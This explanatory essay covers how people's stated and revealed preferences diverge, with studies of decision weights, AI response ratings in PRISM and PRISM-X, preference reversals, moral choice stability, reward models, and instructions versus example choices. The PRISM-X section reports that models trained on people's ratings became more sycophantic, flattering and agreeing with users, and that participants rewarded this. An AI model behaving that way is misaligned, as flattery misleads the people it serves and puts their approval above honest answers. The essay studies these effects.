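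Suppose a person would pay 10 a month in extra rent for every minute cut from her commute. She is comparing two flats, and the more expensive one is 15 minutes closer to work, so the shorter commute is worth 15 × 10 = 150 a month to her. If the rents differ by 20 a month, she takes the closer flat and price barely matters. If they differ by 800, she takes the cheaper flat because of its price, even though her tastes haven't changed.

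Decision analysts, who help people make complicated choices, often represent such a comparison with a weighted score,

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂,

where v₁ scores a flat's rent and v₂ scores its commute. Each score runs from 0 for the worse of the available options to 1 for the better, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The weight on rent therefore has to reflect the whole difference between the two rents. If every unit of money and every minute matters equally, it is

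w₁ = difference in rent / (difference in rent + value of the difference in commute).

The table applies this formula to both pairs of flats. It also shows what we would have to infer if she said each time that rent and commute were equally important.

| | Rents differ by 20 | Rents differ by 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight on rent | 12% | 84% |
| Correct weight on commute | 88% | 16% |
| Value of one minute if both weights were 50% | 1.33 a month | 53.33 a month |

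The same answer, "equally important", would imply that she values a minute 40 times as highly in one case as in the other.

A swing-weight question fixes the problem by stating the range. We could ask her to imagine a flat with both the higher rent and the longer commute, and to say which she would rather improve to the better level. We would give that improvement 100 points and ask how many the other is worth. When the rents differ by 20, she should give the commute 100 points and the rent about 13. When they differ by 800, she should give the rent 100 and the commute about 19. Dividing each number by the total gives the weights in the table. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls swing weighting a critical element of the method because it accounts for the difference between the best and worst options as well as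 the importance of each criterion.

### Do people adjust for the range?

When the range of an attribute changes, people adjust the weight they give it too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found this with both methods they tested for obtaining weights. The problem was smaller when they used regression to infer weights from people's judgements than when people compared the attributes directly.

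*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three types of question in two experiments. In an example that Baron describes, people weighed a job's salary, which ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, against its holiday allowance, which ranged from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25 days. Doubling the holiday range should roughly double the weight of holidays relative to salary. When Fischer simply asked people to weight the salary and holiday ranges, the relative weight of holidays did not increase at all.

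Two other types of question came closer to the required doubling. Swing-weight questions asked people to judge the smaller difference as a fraction of the larger. Direct trade-off questions asked them, for example, to lower the top salary until the difference in salary mattered as much as the difference in holidays.

People's answers may be reasonable because they already have a sensible range in mind. In a study reported in 1979, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural-gas plants. Their results suggested that the students were thinking of plausible ranges and saw no reason to change their weights after fairly artificial changes to the list of options. Someone who says that rent is very important may be thinking of rents across her city, which differ by hundreds. Her answer then makes sense, but another person can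 use it only if he knows which range she meant. These ranges may not help much in practice, since von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others.

Including the amounts in a question doesn't guarantee consistent answers either. Baron cites a study in which people said how much they would pay for car safety devices. They offered only 20% more, on average, for a device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 than for one that prevented 4.

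In one of his own experiments, Baron asked 53 people about the time and money they would spend on shopping trips. One question described a $90 CD player at a shop 1.5 hours away and asked how much they would pay to buy it from a shop only 30 minutes away. Judging by their answers, participants valued the hour saved at about $16, but at about $29 when the purchase was a $270 television. Baron attributes the difference to people judging an extra cost as a proportion of the price, even though the extra money would buy the same things in either case.

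Baron thinks it may work better to show people the inconsistencies in their answers and let them decide how to resolve them. In an earlier study of health conditions, he and his colleagues found that people did not seriously object to such corrections and that the results of different methods agreed more closely afterwards. This fits the view that preferences are partly constructed. Slovic, quoting his own work with two colleagues, compares the designers of such questions to architects, who help build a value, rather than to archaeologists, who uncover an existing one.

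### What people say they want from an AI system

People who use AI systems are often invited to state general preferences, such as wanting accurate and concise answers. Chen and colleagues tested how well these stated preferences match the responses people rate highly. They analysed PRISM, a public data set in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

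Before talking to any model, the participants rated how important seven qualities were in an AI system's responses, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for being factual and informative, 87 for being well written, 81 for safety, 76 for covering several viewpoints, 70 for creativity and 54 for reflecting the person's own values. Participants could call everything important because they didn't have to rate one quality lower to rate another higher, and 33 people gave all seven the same number. Chen and colleagues therefore worked mainly with relative priorities, meaning how far each rating was above or below the person's own average.

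The participants then held a median of six conversations. They started each one by writing a prompt, which up to four models answered, and they rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, so differences between people or between requests could not explain the results.

Answer length was the quality most strongly associated with high ratings, though the survey had not asked about it. Answers that were one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher, after controlling for the other features measured and the model that wrote the answer. Lists and headings were also associated with higher ratings, while refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" were associated with lower ones.

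Chen and colleagues measured each of the seven qualities in three ways to find out whether stated priorities matched ratings. The table shows how many more points people awarded for a quality when the relative priority they had given it was one standard deviation higher. The figures are averages over the seven qualities, from an analysis that included all three measures.

| Measure of a quality | Example for "factual and informative" | Extra rating points |
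|---|---|---|
| A single feature of the text | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| A mix of 12 text features | The mix that best predicts how factual people find a response | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | How factual other participants found that model's responses | 0.85 |

People who gave priority to factual answers tended to favour models that other people found factual, but did not favour responses with more numbers and names. The difference between the single text features and other people's perceptions was statistically reliable, while the mix of features did not clearly differ from either. Even the largest figure was less than one point on a 100-point scale.

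### Requests and reasons

After each conversation, participants could also write feedback in their own words. Coding rules detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer or more detailed ones from 24%.

These requests did match the ratings. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. A one-standard-deviation change in the balance of requests shifted the weight on length by 0.8 points, and the average weight was 5.6. The link also held when Chen and colleagues counted only requests made before the conversation in question. People's relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict the weight they gave length.

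Surprisingly, people's requests about length did not match the weight they gave length when rating answers in the conversation that prompted the request. This may be because someone who finds all four answers too long can ask for shorter ones without having rated the shortest highest, but the data cannot confirm this. The coding of requests was also rough. About three quarters of the requests it detected were genuine, and it missed roughly four out of five genuine requests.

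The participants also rated their reasons for choosing their favourite answer. These reasons closely matched how they perceived the answer but only weakly matched the text features. Someone who said she chose an answer because it was factual had usually found it factual, but her reason didn't reveal what made it seem that way. Longer answers tended to seem more factual and informative, so length may have influenced her choice without appearing among her reasons. But people gave their reasons and perceptions together, after the conversation, so one may have shaped the other.

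### Four explanations for the weak match

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations, more than one of which could be true.

If people lack insight into which qualities they reward, their priorities should match their ratings poorly however researchers measure those qualities. But the priorities do match the ratings when researchers measure the qualities by other people's perceptions. This counts against limited self-insight as a complete explanation, though people could still be unaware that length influences them.

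There is good evidence for measurement mismatch, meaning that the text features didn't capture what people had in mind. The density of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer, and the number of cautious phrases was almost unrelated to how safe they found it. A person's stated wish for factual answers can't predict her response to a feature that has little to do with being factual.

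The better match could also be a by-product of averaging. Other people's perceptions combine many raters' views, which removes much of the random error. People also usually found that models good at one thing were good at everything, so Chen and colleagues tested whether overall quality explained the match. When they removed overall quality, a smaller match of 0.29 points remained. When they deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as safety with creativity, the average match was close to zero. Overall quality therefore doesn't fully explain the match, but averaging may still account for part of the advantage over text features.

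Finally, people may want different things in different contexts. Response length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. A person who wants one line about a train time may want several paragraphs about an election, so no single rating of how much length matters could describe her preference. This is another form of the range problem, because the question leaves out something the answer depends on.

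Measurement mismatch and context have the clearest support, but the study could not separate all four explanations. The comparison of the three measures is exploratory because Chen and colleagues added it after writing their analysis plan. Their planned test used only the single text features and found no reliable match.

### Were concrete requests better because they were concrete?

The study gives some support for asking directly about length if the aim is to get the length right. It doesn't show that concrete requests are better than general priorities overall, because the requests also differed from the priorities in topic and timing.

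Chen and colleagues compared the successful requests, which concerned length, with the weight on length. The survey had no question about length, so its seven priorities had little chance of predicting that weight. People also stated their priorities before seeing any responses and made their requests afterwards. In a fairer test, people would answer a general and a concrete question about the same quality at the same time, for example "How important are short answers to you?" and "Should this answer be shorter?" Chen and colleagues propose such an experiment.

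The study was also observational, so it can't establish that making an answer longer would raise its rating. The data come from crowdworkers in short sessions in late 2023, and the models were told to keep each response under 50 words. Readers may welcome an extra sentence in a 50-word answer but find it tiresome in a 1,000-word one, so results could be quite different for newer models, which often write at length.

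### How much does individual data help?

If a person can't fully describe her preferences, an AI system might learn them from her ratings instead. This would help only if people's preferences differ and each person's ratings reveal those differences. Chen and colleagues found evidence of stable differences, above all in how much people reward length. On one scale, the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would reward shorter answers.

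However, six conversations were far too few to identify those people. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of her conversations, the correlation between the halves averaged only 0.02. Correlations were similarly low in their simulations, even when the simulated people had stable differences of the size the researchers had estimated.

Personal information added little to predictions of which of two responses a person would rate higher. A model based on everyone's ratings was correct for 65.8% of pairs. Adding the person's written feedback from other conversations improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, and adding their stated priorities produced no detectable improvement. A better statistical model that used no personal information improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

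*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation on people instead of only on stored ratings. In 2025, the study brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, and each talked to four AI models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model. The second was the same model further trained on the preferences of all the original participants. The third was trained similarly but also learned a short code for each participant, which adapted its answers to that person's earlier ratings. The fourth was a generic model given a written profile of the participant, which sometimes contained only demographic details and sometimes also summarised their preferences.

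| Model | Share of trials in which people preferred its first answer | Average rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the individual's ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on people's ratings in general. Adapting the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. When participants ranked the four models after full conversations, the difference between the two trained models was not statistically significant.

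Answer length again complicates the comparison. The two trained models wrote longer first answers than the generic model, and the model with the written profile wrote the shortest. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would prefer an answer. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the differences between the models shrank considerably, though the individually trained model kept an advantage over the generic one. The poor result for written profiles is therefore weak evidence against telling an AI system what one wants. The trained models were also more sycophantic (they agreed with and flattered people more), and participants tended to reward this.

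The small benefit of individual training doesn't mean that everyone wants the same thing. Each participant supplied only a handful of conversations, and Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests that is too few. Kirk and colleagues also point out that a model trained on everyone's ratings can learn what people usually want when they ask a certain kind of question, so a person's prompt already reveals some of her preferences.

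The participants' general statements were stable over two years. In 2023, each participant wrote a short description of how an AI system should behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed the participants these descriptions two years later, 92% agreed that they still reflected their preferences, and fewer than half made any changes. This probably overstates the stability, because it is easier to agree with one's own words than to write the same thing again. Even a stable description may be a poor guide to which of two answers a person will prefer.

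Concrete judgements were not perfectly stable either. Participants rated and ranked the four models after the same conversations, but they ranked their highest-rated model first in only 69% of cases.

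## How far can concrete choices be trusted as a record of what people want?

Concrete choices are good evidence of what a person prefers under the conditions in which she chose, but she can seem to want a different option when those conditions change. People often choose one of two bets and then put a higher price on the other. They also change some of their answers when asked about the same moral case on another day, mainly when the options are closely balanced. An AI system trained on people's choices can inherit these inconsistencies.

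### The case for choices

Choosing between two answers forces a trade-off, whereas the participants in PRISM could say that all seven qualities of an answer were very important. Choices can also have real consequences, as they did for the students in Haifa, who were paid according to the option they picked. And people can choose without describing their motives, so it matters less if they understand them poorly.

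Economists have long relied on these advantages of concrete choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that standard economic theory infers a person's preferences from her choices and represents their strength with numbers called utilities. Many AI researchers make the same assumption when they train systems on human feedback. If a person's answers depended only on such utilities, she would rank two options the same way whether she chose between them or put a price on each.

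### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets such as these:

- **P bet:** a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1 (expected value $3.95)
- **$ bet:** a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2 (expected value $3.94)

In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each of 12 pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets again, one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The table shows how often each combination of answers occurred for six of the pairs, which had no bets in common. The other six pairs gave almost identical results.

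| | Priced the P bet higher | Priced the $ bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the P bet, they priced the $ bet higher about five times out of six, a pattern called a preference reversal. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the $ bet and pricing the P bet higher, was rare. The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen. These ratings were as high in the reversals as in the consistent answers, so the students were not simply indifferent between the bets.

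Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a student truly prefers the P bet with probability p, and makes mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If a, b, c and d are the four shares in the table, read row by row, then

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is 0.5, so no value of p fits the data. Even at 0.5, random mistakes would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but one was almost 14 times as common as the other.

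The two psychologists suggest that people use different methods for the two tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downward, usually by too little. The P bet's $4 prize is nearly certain, so it needs hardly any adjustment, whereas the $16 prize needs a large one. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, varying the amount to win affected only people's prices, and varying the amount to lose affected only their choices.

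A third experiment tested whether reversals would persist with real money and careful instruction. Fourteen students played the bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8. After a student named his selling price for a bet, the wheel produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise he played it. His best strategy was to name exactly what the bet was worth to him, because a higher price could make him turn down an offer he would rather accept. Eleven of the 14 students still reversed at least once in the predicted direction.

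Economists were sceptical, and Grether and Plott (1979) designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove most of the reversals, but the reversals persisted, and many later experiments have replicated them.

We can't tell from a preference reversal whether the choice or the price is the better record of what someone wants. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, offer some support for choices. They inferred each bet's value to a person from her repeated choices between bets and sure amounts of money. These values mostly agreed with her direct choices between the bets. When the same people stated their values directly, the usual reversals were common again.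 People's choices were therefore fairly consistent with one another, and most of the conflict was between choosing and pricing.

This evidence favours choices over prices, but consistency among choices does not make them correct. All of these choices involved described bets, and the description-experience gap shows that choices can also change with how people learn about their options. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the bets being played before they chose and named prices. Reversals became less common, but the usual kind still outnumbered the opposite kind.

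### Judging options alone and side by side

The students chose between bets side by side but priced them one at a time. One student, whom Lichtenstein and Slovic call M. K., thought this explained his reversal. He had chosen the bet more likely to win, but his view of the other bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something."

Options can rank differently when people see them separately than when they see them together, because some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Suppose one person sees only a freshly painted flat that needs 180 units of heating energy a year per square metre, and another sees only a shabby flat that needs 90. Unless they know a lot about heating, neither can tell whether the figure is good or bad, but both can see what condition the flat is in, so the painted flat may get the higher rating. Someone who sees both flats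 can tell that the painted one needs twice as much heating per square metre, and may choose the shabby one.

Neither way of judging is always better. Comparing flats lets a person use the heating figure, but it can also draw her attention to a difference she would never notice once she lived there. The same problem arises when people compare two AI answers side by side, because a user normally reads only one. People may choose a slightly fuller answer even though they would have been just as satisfied with the shorter one had they read only that one.

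However, the lack of a comparison does not seem to be an important cause of the reversals with bets. In *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024) varied how easily people could remember one bet while evaluating the other. The rate of reversals didn't change as M. K.'s explanation would predict. Pricing seems to cause reversals mainly because it focuses people on the amount they could win.

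### The same moral case on another day

People sometimes reverse their preferences when the task changes. They may also answer differently when the same task is repeated, which matters for AI systems that learn moral preferences from a single survey.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases came up in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The following case comes from the second of two studies.

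| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Hours of work a week after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Participants gave the kidney to patient A 63% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues measured each person's stability as the share of that person's answers that matched the more frequent one. Stability averaged 86% in this case and between 86% and 88% in all three controversial cases. In three uncontroversial cases, where nearly everyone chose the same patient, it was at least 99%. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed in this study never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

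A second survey would contradict the first more often than these rates suggest, because a person who gives her usual answer 86% of the time could give her less frequent answer in either survey. Based on the average stability and how much it varies between people, two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the case above would conflict about one time in five. Even someone who tossed a coin to decide on each of 20 occasions would have an expected stability of about 59%, because one answer usually comes up more often by chance.

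People changed their answers more often when the two patients seemed about equally deserving to them. Haste does not explain the changes. In the controversial cases, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, and they looked no more consistent when only slower answers were analyzed.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They described each patient with eight attributes, including child dependants, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the case, and less often when nearly every attribute favoured the same patient.

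Of the 1,410 people who took part, fewer than a third gave valid answers in three sessions, and those who did may not be typical. The participants were also members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and doctors who allocate real kidneys might be more consistent.

Some of the changes may reflect shifts in people's views, not just random variation. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then used the models to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 83% of pairs. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models fitted to those answers matched on 89%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from fitting each model to only 60 answers, but some came from people's inconsistency or changing views.

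Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between a person's sessions fell slightly as the time between them grew. Some people relied on fewer attributes in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Others kept using many attributes but weighted them differently. An AI developer would want to follow a considered change of mind and ignore fatigue, but can't tell from the choices alone which has occurred.

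### How an AI system learns from comparisons

People don't always make the same choice when they are offered the same simple gamble again. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize. One man always refused when the prize was 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, he accepted more often as the prize grew.

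The Bradley-Terry formula describes this kind of gradual change. It gives each option a score, and the probability that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, if a share q of people prefer A, the fitted difference is ln(q / (1 − q)), the logarithm of the odds. Only differences matter, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

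In the kidney studies, a patient's score is a weighted sum of attributes, such as years of life gained and years on the waiting list. The researchers choose the weights that best fit a person's answers. For language models, developers need to score responses they have never seen before, so they use a reward model, often a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and produces a score. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of

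ln P(preferred response beats rejected response)

over all of the comparisons. Developers can then train the AI system to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, uses the same kind of formula to train the system on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Under this formula, inconsistent answers help measure how close two options are. If a person chooses patient A on 86% of occasions, the fitted difference is about 1.8. If she chooses patient A every time, her answers set no upper limit on the difference. The kidney data fit this, since people changed their answers more when the patients' fitted scores were close. Keswani and colleagues calculated those scores from other cases, so the repeated answers could not have produced the pattern by themselves.

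However, the formula gives the same fitted score whether individuals waver or the group is divided. If 86% of comparisons favour A, everyone may be leaning toward A, or 86% of people may firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. In the second case, the system will consistently disappoint those who prefer B.

Instability also limits how well any system can predict a person's choices. Keswani and colleagues fitted neural networks to each participant's answers. With a Bradley-Terry network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. Some of these errors were unavoidable. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, even a perfect model of her will be wrong on those occasions. But predictions for the least stable group also generally got worse as time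 passed after training, which random variation alone would not cause.

### One gamble with two scores

The 2004 choice shares illustrate how a question's format could affect a reward model, but they don't demonstrate that effect, because the students were not training an AI system. Option A is the 80% chance to win $4, and option B is the sure $3.

| Choices used to fit the model | Share choosing the gamble | Fitted score difference |
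|---|---|---|
| From description | 36% | −0.6 |
| From experience | 88% | +2.0 |
| Equal mix of both | 62% | +0.5 |
| Three quarters from description | 49% | −0.04 |

A system trained on the first set of choices would learn that people prefer the sure $3, while one trained on the second would learn that they strongly prefer the gamble. Combining the sets doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on how many choices of each kind the developer happened to collect. With an equal mix, the gamble gets the higher score, but with three choices from description for every one from experience, the two options score almost the same.

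Some of the samplers had never seen the gamble pay nothing, so they were choosing with different information. The change in score therefore doesn't mean that people's wants changed by 2.6 points. A reward model that receives only the labels "gamble" and "sure amount" can't separate a difference in information from a difference in taste. With only 25 people in each group, the exact scores are also uncertain.

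### Ways to deal with inconsistent choices

One response is to average over several formats. This works well when the developer can make errors cancel out. Both kidney studies, for example, randomly switched which patient appeared on the left, so a habit of choosing the left-hand patient would not systematically favour either one. But averaging can't remove an error that usually runs in the same direction, such as overpricing the $ bet. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that collecting more answers doesn't remove survey biases, such as a tendency to agree or to pick the first item in a list.

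Averaging over people raises a separate problem. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), models of individual participants predicted kidney decisions better than models of groups. They also outperformed models built around people's stable preferences, so discarding unstable answers may lose useful information.

A second approach is to add a term for the format to the score difference. In the illustration, the gamble could have an underlying advantage of 0.7, which description lowers by 1.3 and experience raises by 1.3. But the same choices would fit equally well if description revealed people's true preference and experience added 2.6, or if experience revealed it and description subtracted 2.6. The developer can't determine which is right from the choices alone, so they have to assume which format to trust.

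This difficulty is general. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, some researchers have proposed building known biases into models of human choice, and others have proposed learning the biases from data. The first method fails if the list of biases is incomplete. Against the second, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a preference for simple explanations can't separate people's biases from their wants. In the extreme case, the same data fit both a person who competently pursues what she wants and one who competently pursues the opposite of what she wants.

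Developers can also change the format, but it is hard to know whether the change is an improvement. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students for the highest price they would pay for a bet, instead of the lowest price they would accept to sell it, the usual reversals fell from 42.5% of answers to 27.1%, but opposite reversals rose from 3.1% to 12.7%. The two experiments used different bets and students, so the wording may not explain the whole change. In the third experiment, which had real stakes, long instructions and practice, the usual reversals still made up 32% of answers.

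A third option is to ask again. This shows which answers are close calls and averages out lapses of attention, but it doesn't remove a bias that the question produces. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student in the third experiment who all three times chose the bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning. Yet he priced that bet at 400 points each time and the other bet at 500, 650 and 550, so his prices contradicted his choices every time.

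When someone's answers change over time, a developer who asks again must also decide which answers to use. Keswani and colleagues describe methods that give more weight to recent choices, which suit a person who has changed her mind for good reasons, and others that reduce the influence of noisy choices, which suit a person who was tired. They argue that choosing between these methods requires asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

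Finally, people can correct their own inconsistencies. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students from their third experiment and pointed out the reversals. Six students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. For those who would not, the interviewer described a money pump, a series of trades that exploits inconsistent preferences. With the final prices of the student above, it would work as follows:

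1. He buys the $ bet from the interviewer for 550 points, the value he put on it.
2. He swaps it for the P bet, which he said he would rather play.
3. He sells the P bet back for 400 points, the value he put on that.

He has now lost 150 points and owns neither bet, and the interviewer can start again. Three more students changed an answer after hearing about the money pump, while two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

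These interviews show that many people will revise inconsistent answers when they see the inconsistency, as participants in Baron's health study also did. They are weaker evidence that the revised answers are closer to what people want, because the interviewer became more directive with anyone who resisted. The two people who refused may also have had a good reason, since they would lose nothing unless someone actually offered them the trades.

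## Should people tell an AI system what they want, or show it by choosing?

People convey what they want slightly better by choosing than by telling when an AI system will face decisions much like those they have already made. Telling works better when they know which rule they want the system to follow and the rule is hard to guess from a few examples. Both methods can lead to errors, because people differ in how well they write instructions and an AI system may choose differently when the same odds are presented in another format.

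In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) illustrate the weakness of instructions with a traveller who asks an AI agent, a system that acts on her behalf, to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may book a flight with a very long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. Her earlier bookings might have revealed that she avoids long layovers. She can state in one sentence that she refuses to fly on Saturdays for religious reasons, but her bookings might not reveal this, because ten weekday flights could be a coincidence.

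### An experiment with two AI agents

Ellis and Huang compared the two methods in an online experiment with American adults. They analyzed data from 267 people, after excluding 6 who wrote nothing useful and 23 who pasted text into their instructions.

Each person first chose between the two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. The screen showed the prizes and probabilities, along with summary figures such as the average payment. She then wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for her. She could look back at her choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on it. Finally, she chose a lottery from each of 13 new pairs. She didn't know that the researchers would compare these last choices with an agent's predictions, so she had no reason to follow her instruction just to be consistent.

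Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, then predicted her new choices. One received her first 13 choices and the other received her instruction. Her bonus came from a lottery that either she or one of the agents had picked. She didn't know whose pick would count, so she had a financial reason to inform both agents well.

The table shows how often each agent was right. In the easy problems, one lottery was clearly better. The hard problems had closer options or more possible outcomes. The remaining six problems tested for known departures from expected utility theory.

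| Type of problem | Number of problems | Agent with the choices | Agent with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 99% | 95% |
| Hard | 5 | 69% | 66% |
| Tests of expected utility | 6 | 70% | 66% |
| All | 13 | 74% | 71% |

Ellis and Huang also varied what the agent knew about the person.

| Information about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices from easy problems | 68% |
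| Her own instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the instruction if they came from the hard problems or the tests of expected utility, but not if they came from the easy problems. This is presumably because nearly everyone answers easy problems the same way.

### How large is the advantage?

The difference between the two agents was statistically significant but small. The more precise estimate is 3.4 percentage points, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 5.2 points. That is about one more correct prediction per 30 decisions for the agent with the choices, using the 3.4-point estimate.

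The difference looks larger when compared with the 65% that an agent achieved without knowing anything about the person. The instruction added 6 points and the choices added 9, so people's instructions gave the agent about two thirds as much useful information as their choices did. There may not have been much more to learn, because a standard expected-utility model that Ellis and Huang fitted to each person's 13 choices predicted 75% of the new ones, about the same as the agent given those choices. People don't always make the same choice twice, so no method could have reached 100%.

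Several features of the experiment favoured choices. The new problems closely resembled the old ones, and two of them differed only in having prizes ten times larger. The researchers had also picked problems that would reveal differences between people. A real record of someone's purchases may consist mostly of easy decisions, which were the least useful kind in this experiment.

The measure of success also favoured choices, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched what the person chose. If someone writes "always take the higher average payment" but then takes a safer lottery with a lower average, an agent that follows her instruction is marked wrong, even if on reflection she would call her choice a mistake. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when her statements and choices differ, for example because she acts on impulse or wants to give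 a respectable answer.

Finally, the experiment covers only choices between lotteries. These are short and similar in form, and 13 of them take only a few minutes, whereas people can't make 13 trial choices of a surgeon or a house.

### Telling and choosing are both based on description here

Everyone in the experiment, including both agents, read the prizes and probabilities of the lotteries and did not sample outcomes, so the result is distinct from the description-experience gap. The two are easy to confuse because an instruction is a kind of description and a choice is a kind of behaviour.

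All 13 choices were therefore decisions from description. The experiment compared two ways of communicating a preference but did not vary how people learned about the options. We don't know whether choices would still have conveyed more than instructions if people had learned the odds by sampling.

### Why the instructions conveyed less

An instruction might fail because words can't express a preference precisely enough, because the agent misunderstands it, or because the person leaves something out. Ellis and Huang tested these explanations by having Claude Opus 4.5 write an instruction from each person's first 13 choices, using the same information and directions that the person had. An agent given this instruction predicted 73% of the new choices. That was significantly better than with the person's own instruction and not significantly worse than with the choices themselves.

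Written instructions could therefore convey nearly everything useful in the choices, and the agent could follow them, so the shortfall came from what people wrote. Their instructions averaged 239 characters (about 40 words), while the AI's averaged 1,546 characters. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as the AI, which used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people.

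The AI-written instructions also worked for a model that hadn't written them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted 74% of choices with instructions written by Claude. With its own instructions, it predicted only 71%, no better than with the instructions people wrote themselves. Writing a good instruction from 13 choices was apparently difficult for some AI models too.

Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. That fits the evidence that people have limited insight into themselves, but some people may have written too little. Forty words is not much to guide 13 varied decisions, and the bonus may not have been large enough to justify spending time writing more. The gap between the two agents was smaller for people who were more patient and more comfortable with AI. They may have been better at describing their preferences, or they may have tried harder.

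Another piece of evidence is weaker than Ellis and Huang suggest. They report that the gap between the agents essentially closes as people's instructions become more similar in meaning to the AI's. But in their fitted model, the average size of the gap falls only by about half, from 16 points when the two texts have nothing in common to about 8 when they are identical in meaning. The relationship was not significant at the 5% level, and similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap.

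### People who depart from expected utility

The advantage of choices was larger for people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility theory. The $4 gamble can illustrate one of the rules. Suppose a person prefers a sure $3 to an 80% chance of $4. If u is the value she puts on money and u(0) is zero, her choice implies that

u(3) > 0.8 × u(4).

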